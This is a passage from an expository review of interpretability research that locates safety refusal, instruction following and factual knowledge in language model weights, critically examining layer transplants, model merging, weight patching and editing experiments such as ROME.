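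The filter can also let through prompts that the recipient sometimes refuses. If the recipient refuses a prompt 10% of the time, it will probably answer on the first try, so the prompt will pass the filter. It could then refuse the same prompt on a second try without any transplant. Zong and colleagues give no score for the unmodified recipient on the filtered prompts, so some of the lower scores may reflect refusals that the transplant didn't cause. The first five layers, the middle five, the last five and all the attention matrices each produced a score of exactly 8, which is suspicious.

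The agreement across the six searches is stronger evidence than the margins. If every block were equally likely to come first, the chance of all six searches ranking the same one first would be about 1 in 25,000, so layers 8 to 11 probably do have a slight advantage. This block got 13 refusals, compared with about 9 if the 61 from the full MLP transplant were divided equally among the seven blocks.

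The results for half the network are also evidence against refusal being stored in a single location. In the Qwen-based pair, the second half transferred 44 refusals and the first half 24, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern on two of the three tests. Its first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals, while its second half produced 0, 2 and 0.

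Zong and colleagues also tested the block's layers individually in the Qwen-based pair. Layer 8 produced the most refusals, one more than the next-best layer on each test. The results for combinations of layers look erratic. Adding layer 11 to layers 8 and 10 reduced refusals from 7 to 2 on TwinPrompt but increased them from 3 to 10 on AdvBench. Some of this may be real interaction between layers, but 30 prompts with one randomly sampled answer to each are too few to tell.

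### Blocks that work only together

The Llama pair is a better example of interaction between blocks. On TwinPrompt, transplanting its eight MLP blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while transplanting them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the totals were 1 and 17.

The order in which a greedy search adds blocks is a poor guide to how important each block is. With eight blocks, the search tests only 36 of the 255 possible combinations. On TwinPrompt, it passed over layers 20 to 23 seven times because another block always seemed to help more. When it finally added them, refusals rose from 12 to 21, the largest gain in the search. On SGXSTest, adding the same layers to a different set of blocks cut refusals from 8 to 4.

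In the Qwen-based pair, the hybrid with the best combination of six blocks refused 64 of the 100 prompts, three more than the hybrid with all seven. This is weak evidence that including the seventh block reduced refusals. Even if the two hybrids differed on only 12 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±7 points. The search also chose the six blocks using the same prompts, which biases the comparison in their favor.

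Another problem with the Llama pair is that the two models may differ by much more than safety training. Zong and colleagues say that the donor was fine-tuned from the instruct variant of Llama 3.1 8B, but they list the recipient as Llama-3.1-8B, the name of the pretrained model. If they used that model, only the donor has Meta's instruction tuning, which taught it to treat a prompt as a request and answer as an assistant.

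This could explain why transplanting single blocks had so little effect. A model may have to learn to respond to requests before it can refuse them, and a few layers may not be enough to transfer both behaviors. The transplants would then show where the combination is stored, which might differ from where safety training stored refusal. Using the instruct variant as the recipient would avoid this problem, although it would probably refuse many of the prompts already.

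### Harmless requests that the hybrids refused

Copying all the MLP matrices produced 33 wrong refusals as well as the 61 correct ones, which shows that the MLP weights carry both behaviors. This result does not imply that the hybrid would refuse a third of ordinary requests, because the filter had selected harmless prompts that the donor wrongly refused. In the 30-prompt TwinPrompt tests, by contrast, copying all the MLP matrices in the Llama pair produced no wrong refusals, although only five harmless prompts had passed the filter.

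The wrong refusals tended to appear later than the correct ones, as the hybrid received more of the donor's weights. In the Qwen-based pair on TwinPrompt, transferring three MLP blocks produced 16 correct refusals and 2 wrong ones, out of 30 each, while transferring all seven produced 19 and 11. Similarly, on the larger sets, transferring the second half of the network produced 44 correct refusals but only 7 wrong ones.

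Different layers may store the two behaviors, but a single threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model refuses when its estimate of a prompt's danger, multiplied by the strength of its safety training, exceeds 1. A harmful prompt has an estimated danger of 4, and a harmless one that sounds dangerous has 1.5. A hybrid with half the safety update, and therefore a strength of 0.5, would refuse the first (4 × 0.5 = 2) but not the second (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). With the full update, it would refuse both. A partial transplant can therefore be more selective than a full one even if all the layers contribute equally to both kinds of refusal.

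### Safety training in English and questions in Swahili

Safety data, like math data, is mostly in English. Shin and Hwang, in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, tried to move English safety training into models for Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They trained a model for each language on 70,000 to 80,000 general instructions, and a separate safety model on 2,000 English examples. They combined the outer layers of each language's model with the middle layers of the safety model, the same arrangement Bandarkar and colleagues had used for math.

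For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the middle 20 of 32 layers came from the safety model, and for Qwen3 8B, the middle 24 of 36. The table shows the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that each of two AI judges rated unsafe. Each cell gives Gemma 3's figure first and Qwen3Guard's second.

| Model and language | Original model | Language model | English safety model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Korean | 37.8 / 36.1 | 57.9 / 54.8 | 11.8 / 12.4 | 23.6 / 21.7 |
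| Llama, Bengali | 42.8 / 36.6 | 50.0 / 36.9 | 20.0 / 16.6 | 27.3 / 23.2 |
| Llama, Swahili | 55.9 / 14.7 | 58.5 / 17.8 | 33.4 / 10.3 | 40.8 / 14.9 |
| Llama, Telugu | 47.4 / 42.8 | 49.3 / 41.8 | 31.5 / 24.9 | 34.2 / 25.2 |
| Qwen3, Korean | 10.7 / 11.0 | 44.6 / 40.1 | 6.6 / 6.4 | 7.1 / 7.0 |
| Qwen3, Bengali | 32.0 / 17.0 | 36.8 / 20.1 | 31.5 / 14.4 | 31.0 / 15.4 |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 72.9 / 27.2 | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.8 / 31.4 | 74.8 / 29.5 |
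| Qwen3, Telugu | 50.0 / 33.5 | 52.8 / 41.2 | 51.2 / 34.3 | 47.1 / 34.5 |

According to the Gemma judge, the Llama hybrids closed 71 to 85% of the gap between the language model and the safety model. Much of the safety update therefore seems to work from the middle layers, even for questions in languages not used in safety training.

However, the swap also discards the language model's middle layers, and language training had made the models less safe. In Korean, that training raised Qwen3's unsafe rate from 10.7% to 44.6%. The hybrid's rate was 7.1%, but using the original Qwen3's middle layers instead might have produced most of that improvement. Testing such a hybrid would separate the benefit of adding safety training from the benefit of removing language training.

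The swap had almost no effect for Swahili in Qwen3 because the donor had no improvement in Swahili to transfer. English safety training cut the unsafe rate on English prompts from 21.9% to 1.9% but did not lower it on Swahili prompts. The swap result is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores safety.

The Swahili numbers are also unreliable. One judge rated 72.9% of the original Qwen3's answers unsafe, and the other rated 27.2% of the same answers unsafe. Shin and Hwang compared both judges with human ratings of 50 answers per language. Gemma's ratings matched the human ratings for 64% of the Swahili answers and Qwen3Guard's for 70%, whereas Qwen3Guard's matched for all 50 Korean answers.

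A smaller experiment gives a better indication of depth. Shin and Hwang varied how many of the Llama hybrid's outer layers came from the language model. They apparently ran this test in Bengali, since the default result matches the Bengali one. The table gives the unsafe rates from Qwen3Guard.

| Bottom layers from the language model | Top 2 layers | Top 4 layers | Top 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
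| 6 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| 8 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

Giving four more bottom layers to the language model raised the unsafe rate by an average of 9 points, while giving it four more top layers raised it by only 0.4. Layers 6 to 9 therefore mattered much more than layers 26 to 29. This partly supports Zong and colleagues, since layers 8 and 9 are in the block they favor, and it agrees with the larger effect of the first half in their Llama pair. But layers 6 to 9 might matter either because safety training added something to them or because language training had damaged them.

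### Repairing safety after fine-tuning

The same idea can help when fine-tuning on an ordinary task makes a model less safe. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on grade-school math, which raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. They then looked for the parts of the update that pointed away from safe behavior and merged only those with the matching parts of a safety-trained model.

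To choose the parts, they subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the instruct model's to estimate the directions in which safety training had changed each matrix. If too little of the new update lay along those directions, they merged that part. The rate of harmful answers fell to 8.8%, and math accuracy stayed about the same (78.2% before the merge, 78.5% after). Choosing parts by the size of the change worked much worse, with 17.4% harmful answers and 42.1% math accuracy.

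That comparison shows that the direction of an update can be more informative than its size, but it is weaker evidence about where safety is stored. The merge added new safety training, which is probably why the final model was safer than the original. Djuhera and colleagues also estimated the safety directions from the whole difference between the pretrained and instruct models, which includes everything else that instruction tuning taught.

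The paper reports merging 29 "layers" in Llama 3.1 and 34 in the Qwen models. The Qwen models have only 28 transformer layers, so "layers" must mean smaller units here, presumably individual weight matrices. The merged units could be spread across much of the network, even if they make up a small part of the update.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested individual layers more directly in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic*. Their method merges two models by copying selected weights from one into the other. In one experiment, they merged a reasoning model with a safety-trained model, and the result did better than both originals on all seven safety tests.

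Lin and colleagues tested which layers contributed to a merged model's safety gains by restoring selected layers to their values before the merge. Restoring most of the layers lowered the score on three safety tests. Some layers mattered more than others, and restoring a few slightly improved the score. They concluded that the safety gains were spread over many layers.

This tests necessity, whereas Zong and colleagues tested whether a block was sufficient, so the two results are compatible. Both make sense if refusal depends on many layers working together, as it seems to in the Llama pair.

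However, the merged model outperformed both parents, so its scores do not come only from the safety-trained one. Some layers may have helped by making the two sets of weights work better together, without storing any safety training themselves.

Freezing experiments also give little support to the idea that refusal is stored in a single location. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that freezing the layers where a test had located refusal did not reliably preserve refusal during later fine-tuning, although it helped in milder cases.

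### Where activations distinguish harmful requests

Activation studies have linked refusal to a few directions in the residual stream. They can also show at what depth a model begins to represent harmful and harmless requests differently.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, used this to decide which layers to train. They recorded the vector at the last token of each prompt and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts. For each layer, they calculated:

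gap = (similarity between two harmless prompts + similarity between two harmful prompts) / 2 − similarity between a harmless and a harmful prompt

For example, if the three average similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the gap is 0.25. The researchers then chose the window of layers, about a third of the network long, in which the gap grew fastest. This was layers 12 to 22 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, layers 13 to 26 in Llama-2-13B-Chat, and layers 15 to 23 in Gemma-7B-it.

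The average growth in the gap across a window depends only on the gap's size at the two ends, because the changes in between add up to the total. The method therefore finds a broad region where harmful and ordinary requests move apart, but doesn't show which layers inside it cause the separation. The separation might also reflect topic, since harmful prompts tend to be about different things from ordinary ones.

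Chen and colleagues then trained different parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous while still refusing harmful ones. The table shows the average share of these harmless prompts that the model answered across five tests.

| Layers trained | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| 1 to 11 | 81.3% |
| 12 to 22 | 90.9% |
| 23 to 32 | 76.6% |
| All | 90.9% |
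| 13 only | 73.6% |
| 14 to 24 | 80.9% |

Training the chosen window worked as well as training the whole network, and better than training the layers before or after it. But training only the early layers still produced 67% of the improvement, and training only the late layers produced 51%. As in the earlier experiments with damaged image classifiers, these results show where a change is easiest to make, which may not be where the original problem is.

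Moving the best window two layers deeper, to layers 14 to 24 (the last row), lost about a third of the improvement, which is surprising because nine of its eleven layers stayed the same. Layer 13 alone achieved 40% of the improvement. The start of the window may be especially important, but each result comes from a single training run, and another run might give a smaller difference.

The chosen window shares at most one layer with layers 8 to 11, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. The two results may still be compatible, because weights in layers 8 to 11 could write a signal into the residual stream that later layers amplify. The gap would then grow most in those later layers. *RefusalGuard* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning disturbed the activations linked to refusal most in the middle-to-late layers, though some of that damage could have been passed on from earlier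 layers.

No one has yet tested this explanation on a single pair of models. Copying layers 8 to 11 from a safety-trained donor and measuring the gap at every later layer would show whether the transplant produces the separation. If the transplant did not, the two methods would probably be detecting different parts of the process, such as recognizing a harmful request and deciding to refuse it.

A more detailed activation experiment suggests that whole layers are too coarse a unit. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual MLP neurons, the hidden units inside an MLP module. They gave Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models safety training and identified the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most, about 3 to 6% of the total. Then, at every step as a model without safety training wrote its answers, they replaced those neurons'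 activations with the safety-trained model's.

This closed 81 to 102% of the gap in safety scores on one set of harmful prompts and 71 to 82% on another. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons, drawn from the same layers in the same proportions, had no effect. The result therefore depended on which neurons the researchers copied within each layer, not just on the choice of layers.

The experiment cannot show whether refusal is stored mainly in MLP or attention modules. The safety training only rescaled activations inside the MLP modules, so it could not have stored anything in the attention weights. The copied activations also included the effects of everything earlier in the network.

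## Instruction following, tested by patching both weights and activations

If a prompt asks for a story without commas, a pretrained model will often use commas anyway. Instruction tuning teaches it to do what the prompt asks. Sun and colleagues looked for the weights responsible by moving both weights and activations from instruction-tuned models into their pretrained versions, using the same prompts and score for both methods. In the earlier comparisons, the two methods could disagree because the models, tasks or scores differed, but here the main difference is the method.

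### Copying one component at a time

Weight patching is a transplant on a much smaller scale than a layer. The donor is the instruction-tuned model and the recipient is the base (pretrained) model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same prompt, including the instruction, and measure how strongly each forms an internal state linked to following that instruction.
2. Copy the weights of one component from the donor into the recipient.
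3. Run the hybrid on the same prompt and calculate how much of the gap in that state the transplant closed.
4. Undo the transplant and repeat with the next component.

The components are attention heads and individual MLP neurons. For each neuron, Sun and colleagues copied all three sets of weights: the gate and up weights, which determine how strongly it responds, and the down weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. For each head, they copied only the query weights, which help determine where it attends, and the output weights, which determine how its result enters the residual stream. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in the newer Llama models, so copying them would change several heads at once.

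This omission could matter because a head's score cannot reflect anything that instruction tuning stored in the key and value matrices. These matrices hold a quarter of the attention weights in the 3-billion-weight model and half in the 13-billion-weight one. Value matrices determine what information a head picks up, and they were among the weights that Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts selected most often.

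For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patched activations. They gave both models the same prompt and copied one component's activation at a time from the instruction-tuned model into the base model.

### Choosing the internal state

One neuron will rarely decide whether a whole story contains a comma, so a score based on the final answer would be 0 for almost every component. An internal state can register much smaller effects. To define it, Sun and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included the instruction. At each layer, they averaged the difference in the residual stream at a fixed position:

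v = average of (state with the instruction − state without it)

They then added each layer's v to the base model as it ran, and kept the layer where this best restored instruction following. This was layer 17 of 28 in Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 27 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. The score F is the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and v, and a component's recovery fraction is:

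average over prompts of (F of hybrid − F of base) / (F of tuned − F of base)

Adding v brought the base models close to the tuned models' accuracy, and slightly above it on a few tasks. This shows that the direction can produce the behavior, which successful probing would not show.

The results cover only six instructions from IFEval, a set in which a program can check whether each instruction was followed. The others did not give a direction strong enough to use. The six were writing without commas, writing in capitals, adding a title in double angle brackets, dividing the answer into sections, highlighting sections, and putting the answer in quotation marks. The findings may not apply to instructions that no single direction can represent.

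The weights after layer 17 also cannot affect the state at layer 17, so their recovery fraction would be 0 whatever they had learned. A finding that the important weights are "early" therefore means they are early among the layers before that state. For the later components, Sun and colleagues instead measured how close the model's next-token predictions came to the tuned model's.

Averaging fractions can also give too much influence to prompts on which the two models barely differ. Suppose the models' scores differ by 0.5 on nine prompts and by 0.01 on a tenth, and a transplant adds 0.01 to the score on each. The recovery fraction is 2% on the first nine and 100% on the last, so the average is about 12%, although the transplant closed only about 2% of the total gap.

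One check suggests these choices did not determine the result. For the capitals task in the 8-billion-weight model, scoring components by next-token predictions instead of the internal state selected nearly the same heads and neurons.

### Estimating a transplant from gradients

Llama 3.2 3B has 229,376 MLP neurons, and testing them all individually took about 25 hours. Sun and colleagues therefore used a faster estimate. Training changes each weight p by some amount Δₚ. If the changes are small, the score after copying a component is approximately:

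F(base + Δ) ≈ F(base) + sum of Δₚ × ∂F/∂p

The sum covers the component's weights, and the gradient ∂F/∂p is the rate at which the score changes with weight p in the base model. Subtracting F(base) from both sides and dividing by the gap between the two models' scores gives the estimated recovery fraction. One backward pass gives the gradients for every weight, so this method can estimate the fraction for every component at once.

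The estimate treats the score as a straight line, so it fails when the score curves sharply over the distance the weights moved. Suppose a neuron's effect is g × u × d, with one number for each of its three sets of weights. If fine-tuning raises all three from 1 to 1.1, the effect grows by 0.331 and the estimate is 0.3. If it raises them from 0.1 to 1, the effect grows by 0.999 but the estimate is only 3 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.027. The method could therefore overlook a neuron that did almost nothing before fine-tuning.

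Attention heads have a similar problem. When a head gives a token almost no attention, small changes in the head's weights barely alter that, so the gradient can be tiny even if fine-tuning eventually makes the head attend strongly to the token.

The estimate also misses the effects that single transplants miss. In the earlier a × b example, the gradient for each switch is 0 in the base model, and so is the effect of transplanting either switch alone.

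The table compares the estimate with exact weight patching. Overlap is the share of the top 20 heads or top 1,000 neurons that appears in both rankings, averaged over the six tasks.

| Model | Overlap for heads | Overlap for neurons | Time for exact neuron patching | Time for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.0% | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
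| Llama 2 13B | 66.0% | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

These overlaps are far above what chance would produce, which is under 1% for neurons. But in the two larger models, about half of the top neurons differ between the two rankings.

The main text describes the gradient estimate as a way to screen neurons before exact patching. According to the appendix, though, Sun and colleagues ranked the neurons directly from the estimate and ran exact neuron patching only in a limited set of cases, to compare efficiency. Later experiments did transplant groups of the chosen neurons.

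### Early neurons and middle heads

On the capitals task, activation patching ranked attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest. Sun and colleagues describe the overlap between the two rankings as limited, and they found the same pattern in all three Llama models.

They conclude that neurons in early layers produce the signal to follow an instruction, attention heads in the middle layers gather it and pass it on, and neurons in later layers turn it into output. This fits their argument that activation patching can be biased toward components that only collect signals from earlier layers. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue similarly for moving weights instead of activations when studying facts, because replacing part of the residual stream overwrites the information already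 in it.

To test this account, Sun and colleagues knocked out groups of components in the tuned model and transplanted the same groups into the base model. On the capitals task, knocking out a few of the heads that activation patching ranked highest sharply reduced performance, but transplanting their weights restored little of the behavior. Knocking out the early neurons that weight patching chose did more damage, and transplanting them restored much more of the behavior.

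The contrast between heads and neurons is partly due to size. The experiments transplanted equal percentages of each, from 1 to 5%, but in the 3-billion-weight model the neurons hold about four times as many weights as the heads' query and output matrices (2.1 billion and 0.5 billion). Zong and colleagues' comparison of MLP and attention weights has the same problem.

Comparing neurons with neurons is fairer. Neurons chosen by weight patching restored more instruction following than the same number chosen by activation patching. Weight patching had an advantage because it chose neurons by the estimated effect of transplanting them. But it estimated the effect on an internal state, whereas the final test measured whether the model followed the instruction, so the result is still good evidence that these neurons' updates can help produce the behavior.

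The evidence that the neurons' weight updates are necessary is weaker, because knocking out a neuron seems to mean ablating it, not restoring its base weights.

### Tracing the signal back from the heads

If early neurons supply the signal that the middle heads gather, tracing back from those heads should lead to the same neurons. For each of the top 20 heads from activation patching, Sun and colleagues calculated which changes to its input would most increase the score F. They then found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight updates contributed most to those changes, and compared them with the neurons that weight patching ranked highest.

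The overlap averaged 35% in the 3-billion-weight model, 34% in the 8-billion-weight model and 37% in the 13-billion-weight model. For the best-matching head on each task, it averaged 54 to 57%. The overlap varied widely between tasks. In the smallest model, for example, the average over 20 heads was 51% for writing in capitals and 25% for avoiding commas.

This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because some overlap is built into the calculation. Both rankings multiply the same weight updates by gradients derived from the same score. The direct ranking adds up a neuron's estimated effects along every route to the chosen state, and tracing from a head counts the effects that reach that head's input. Tracing back from random heads in the same layers would show how much overlap to expect from the calculation alone.

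The heads may also store part of what instruction tuning taught. Sun and colleagues found that the most important heads attended to the instruction much more in the tuned model than in the base model, and they interpret this as routing rather than storage. But according to the appendix, they chose these heads by weight patching, so copying the heads' own query and output weights had helped restore the state. If new query weights make a head attend to instructions, training has stored something in that head, even if only where to attend.

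Ranking neurons by their gate, up or down weights separately gives a similar result. The gate or up weights alone recovered much of the full neuron ranking, while the down weights alone did much worse. Transplanting neurons chosen by their gate and up weights together restored the most. Instruction tuning may therefore have changed what these neurons respond to more than what they add to the residual stream.

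The early neurons also seemed to depend on one another. Knocking out a fairly small group of them could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behavior. The later neurons' effects were closer to additive.

### One pattern but different neurons

The six instructions do not seem to share one set of weights. Few of the top heads or neurons were the same across tasks, and transplanting 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction. The general arrangement was more consistent. Sun and colleagues also report the contrast between heads and neurons in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, but in those models they tested only the capitals task and did not separate early components from late ones.

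*Patches of Nonlinearity* gives a partly similar account based on activations. It reports that models form a fairly localized representation of the task in their early layers, which determines the pathways that later layers use. It also reports that this representation affects later processing nonlinearly, which is a reason to be cautious about gradient estimates and about describing an instruction with a single direction.

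Sun and colleagues tested their scores in practice by using them to merge specialist versions of Llama 2 13B. For each head or neuron, the specialist with the higher score contributed more of the weights. The merged code and instruction model scored 54.0% on IFEval, compared with 40.3% for plain averaging and 35.5% for the instruction model alone. The method had the highest average score across six benchmarks in three of the four combinations they tried.

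However, its advantage came entirely from IFEval. The table excludes IFEval and averages the other five benchmarks, which cover code, math and general knowledge.

| Models merged | Component scores | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Code and instruction | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Instruction and math | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| All three | 36.9 | 38.1 |

The scores therefore seem useful for merging instruction following but not for code or math. But the IFEval result does not show where the instruction model stored its skill, because plain averaging also beat that model, and using a smaller share of its update may help by itself. Shuffling the component scores within each layer and merging again would show how much the choice of components contributed.

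### Comparing updates without moving them

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, tried to separate instruction-following layers from task layers by comparing weight updates. They needed three related models: a base model, its instruction-tuned version, and a version of that model with further training on a task such as math. For each layer, they calculated:

similarity = cosine of the angle between (instruction-tuned − base) and (task-trained − base)

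Layers with high similarity were treated as mainly instruction-following, and layers with low similarity as mainly task-specific. In Gemma 2 9B, the low-similarity layers were mostly after layer 20.

They then added math and code updates to the instruction-tuned model, giving more weight to layers with low similarity. For Gemma, the weights rose evenly from nearly 0 for the most similar layer to 1 for the least similar, so they added about half as much of each update as ordinary merging with the same overall multiplier. For Llama 3 8B, they used a gentler curve that added about 74% as much as ordinary merging.

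The table shows the results on GSM8K (grade-school math) and HumanEval (programming). The third column is the average share of each task update added per layer.

| Model | Method | Share of update added | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Equal weights | 100% | 72.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Weights by similarity | about 50% | 83.2% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Equal weights | 50% | 83.5% | 64.6% |
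| Gemma 2 9B | Weights by similarity | about 25% | 84.6% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Equal weights | 50% | 66.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Weights by similarity | about 37% | 74.9% | 24.4% |

With the same multiplier, weighting by similarity beat equal weights on both tests in Gemma. But the settings in the second and third rows, which add about the same share of the updates, have almost the same math score, and equal weights did slightly better on code. So most of the advantage may come from adding less of each update, whichever layers it goes into. In Llama, the method raised the math score by 8.3 points but lowered the code score by 9.8, or 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

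None of these tests measured instruction following, so they do not test whether the layers labeled as instruction-following have that role. Chen and colleagues checked whether merging had damaged the models' general quality by measuring how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, which a model can do without following instructions.

The measure itself is also a problem, because the task-trained model's total update includes the instruction update. If I is the size of a layer's instruction update, t is the size of its later task update, and the two point in unrelated directions, then:

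similarity = I / √(I² + t²)

In that case, similarity depends only on the relative sizes of the two updates. If one layer has I = 10 and t = 2, and another has I = 1 and t = 1, their similarities are 0.98 and 0.71. The first layer would count as instruction-following and the second as task-specific, even though task training changed the first layer twice as much.

Early layers may look like instruction-following layers because task training barely changes them. Any layer that task training leaves alone will have a similarity close to 1, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that math training hardly changed the first half of Llama 3.1 8B. The similarity result is consistent with the early neurons Sun and colleagues reported, but it adds little support for them. Similarity only describes the updates and doesn't test whether they change what the model does, as a transplant would.

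A second experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to testing the layers' effects. They took the update that had made a Llama model more willing to answer harmful requests, discarded the layer updates with a similarity above 0.95 (roughly 90% of them), and subtracted the rest from models for five other languages. In German, the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 3.60 to 2.57. A few layers' updates were evidently enough to make the answers safer. However, the layers with low similarity may just be the ones that the uncensored training had changed most. Subtracting the same number of other layers' updates, scaled to the same size, would test whether the choice of layers mattered.

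## Factual knowledge

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored the link between the two names somewhere in its weights. In the best-known attempt to find such links, researchers first studied activations, then tested the result by rewriting facts in the weights.

### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs a model three times on the same sentence:

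1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as these enter the network, which usually makes the model answer wrongly.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token.

The more the third run raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that activation matters. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

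Late layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect, but almost any method would find this because the model makes its prediction there.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP modules look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention modules in higher layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any middle MLP module could store any fact equally well.

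To test this in the weights, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP module, W, as a lookup table: a vector k representing the subject goes in, and a vector with information about the subject comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

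Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. C describes the inputs the matrix normally receives, and including it limits the damage to other facts. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, any input at right angles to k produces the same output as before.

On one test, edits with ROME raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on the rewritten statements from 22.2% to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so a high score on this test alone is weak evidence of where the model had stored the old fact. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, in which ROME's edits carried over to other wordings without changing the model's answers about other subjects. Rival methods achieved only one of these.

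### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict where an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion weights. They edited each fact at several depths and scored the edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

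rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The tracing effect and the rewrite score were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit, yet the edits still worked.

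Some of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, the same condition that causal tracing creates.

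Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing address different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact, and editing to find where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Many layers could store a given fact, although only some of them do. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit at layer 5 might override whatever layer 17 contributes. Similarly, in the damaged image classifiers discussed earlier, training a healthy block could make up for damage in the last layer.

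Tracing may also be more useful for choosing a token and a type of module than for choosing a layer. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject, where tracing had found a strong effect, than at other tokens. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that the middle MLP modules were interchangeable, which would explain why edits succeeded at several middle layers, but not why ROME also worked at layers 1 and 25.

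The opposite inference, that a successful edit shows where a behavior is stored, is even weaker. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthful answering instead of individual facts. They used probing to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then added a fixed vector to their outputs to make the answers more truthful. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

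The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing a random set then often worked as well as editing the chosen one, and both came close to training the output weights of all the heads. They also edited 24 random heads individually. Five of these edits each worked about as well as the full training, though none of the five heads had scored well in probing. A successful edit at one location is therefore poor evidence that the behavior is stored there, unless the researcher has tried equally hard to make edits work elsewhere.

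### Changing the weights partway through a sentence

Facts taught by fine-tuning are easier to study because researchers have the weights from just before and after the model learned them. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on articles and questions about 1,000 invented movies, then had the models complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with".

A transformer applies the same weights at every token, but nothing prevents a researcher from changing them partway through a sentence. Nief and colleagues could process the tokens of "Brad Pitt" with fine-tuned weights and all the others with pretrained weights. Later tokens could still attend to what the fine-tuned weights had computed earlier. This lets the experiment separate two ways of producing the answer:

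- **Enrichment** adds the co-star's name to the residual stream while the model processes "Brad Pitt".
- **Recall** retrieves the co-star's name at the last token, just before the model has to produce it.

| Tokens processed with fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Nearly full accuracy in all four models |
| All tokens except those | Near zero, like the pretrained model |
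| Last token only | Much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| All tokens except the last | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |

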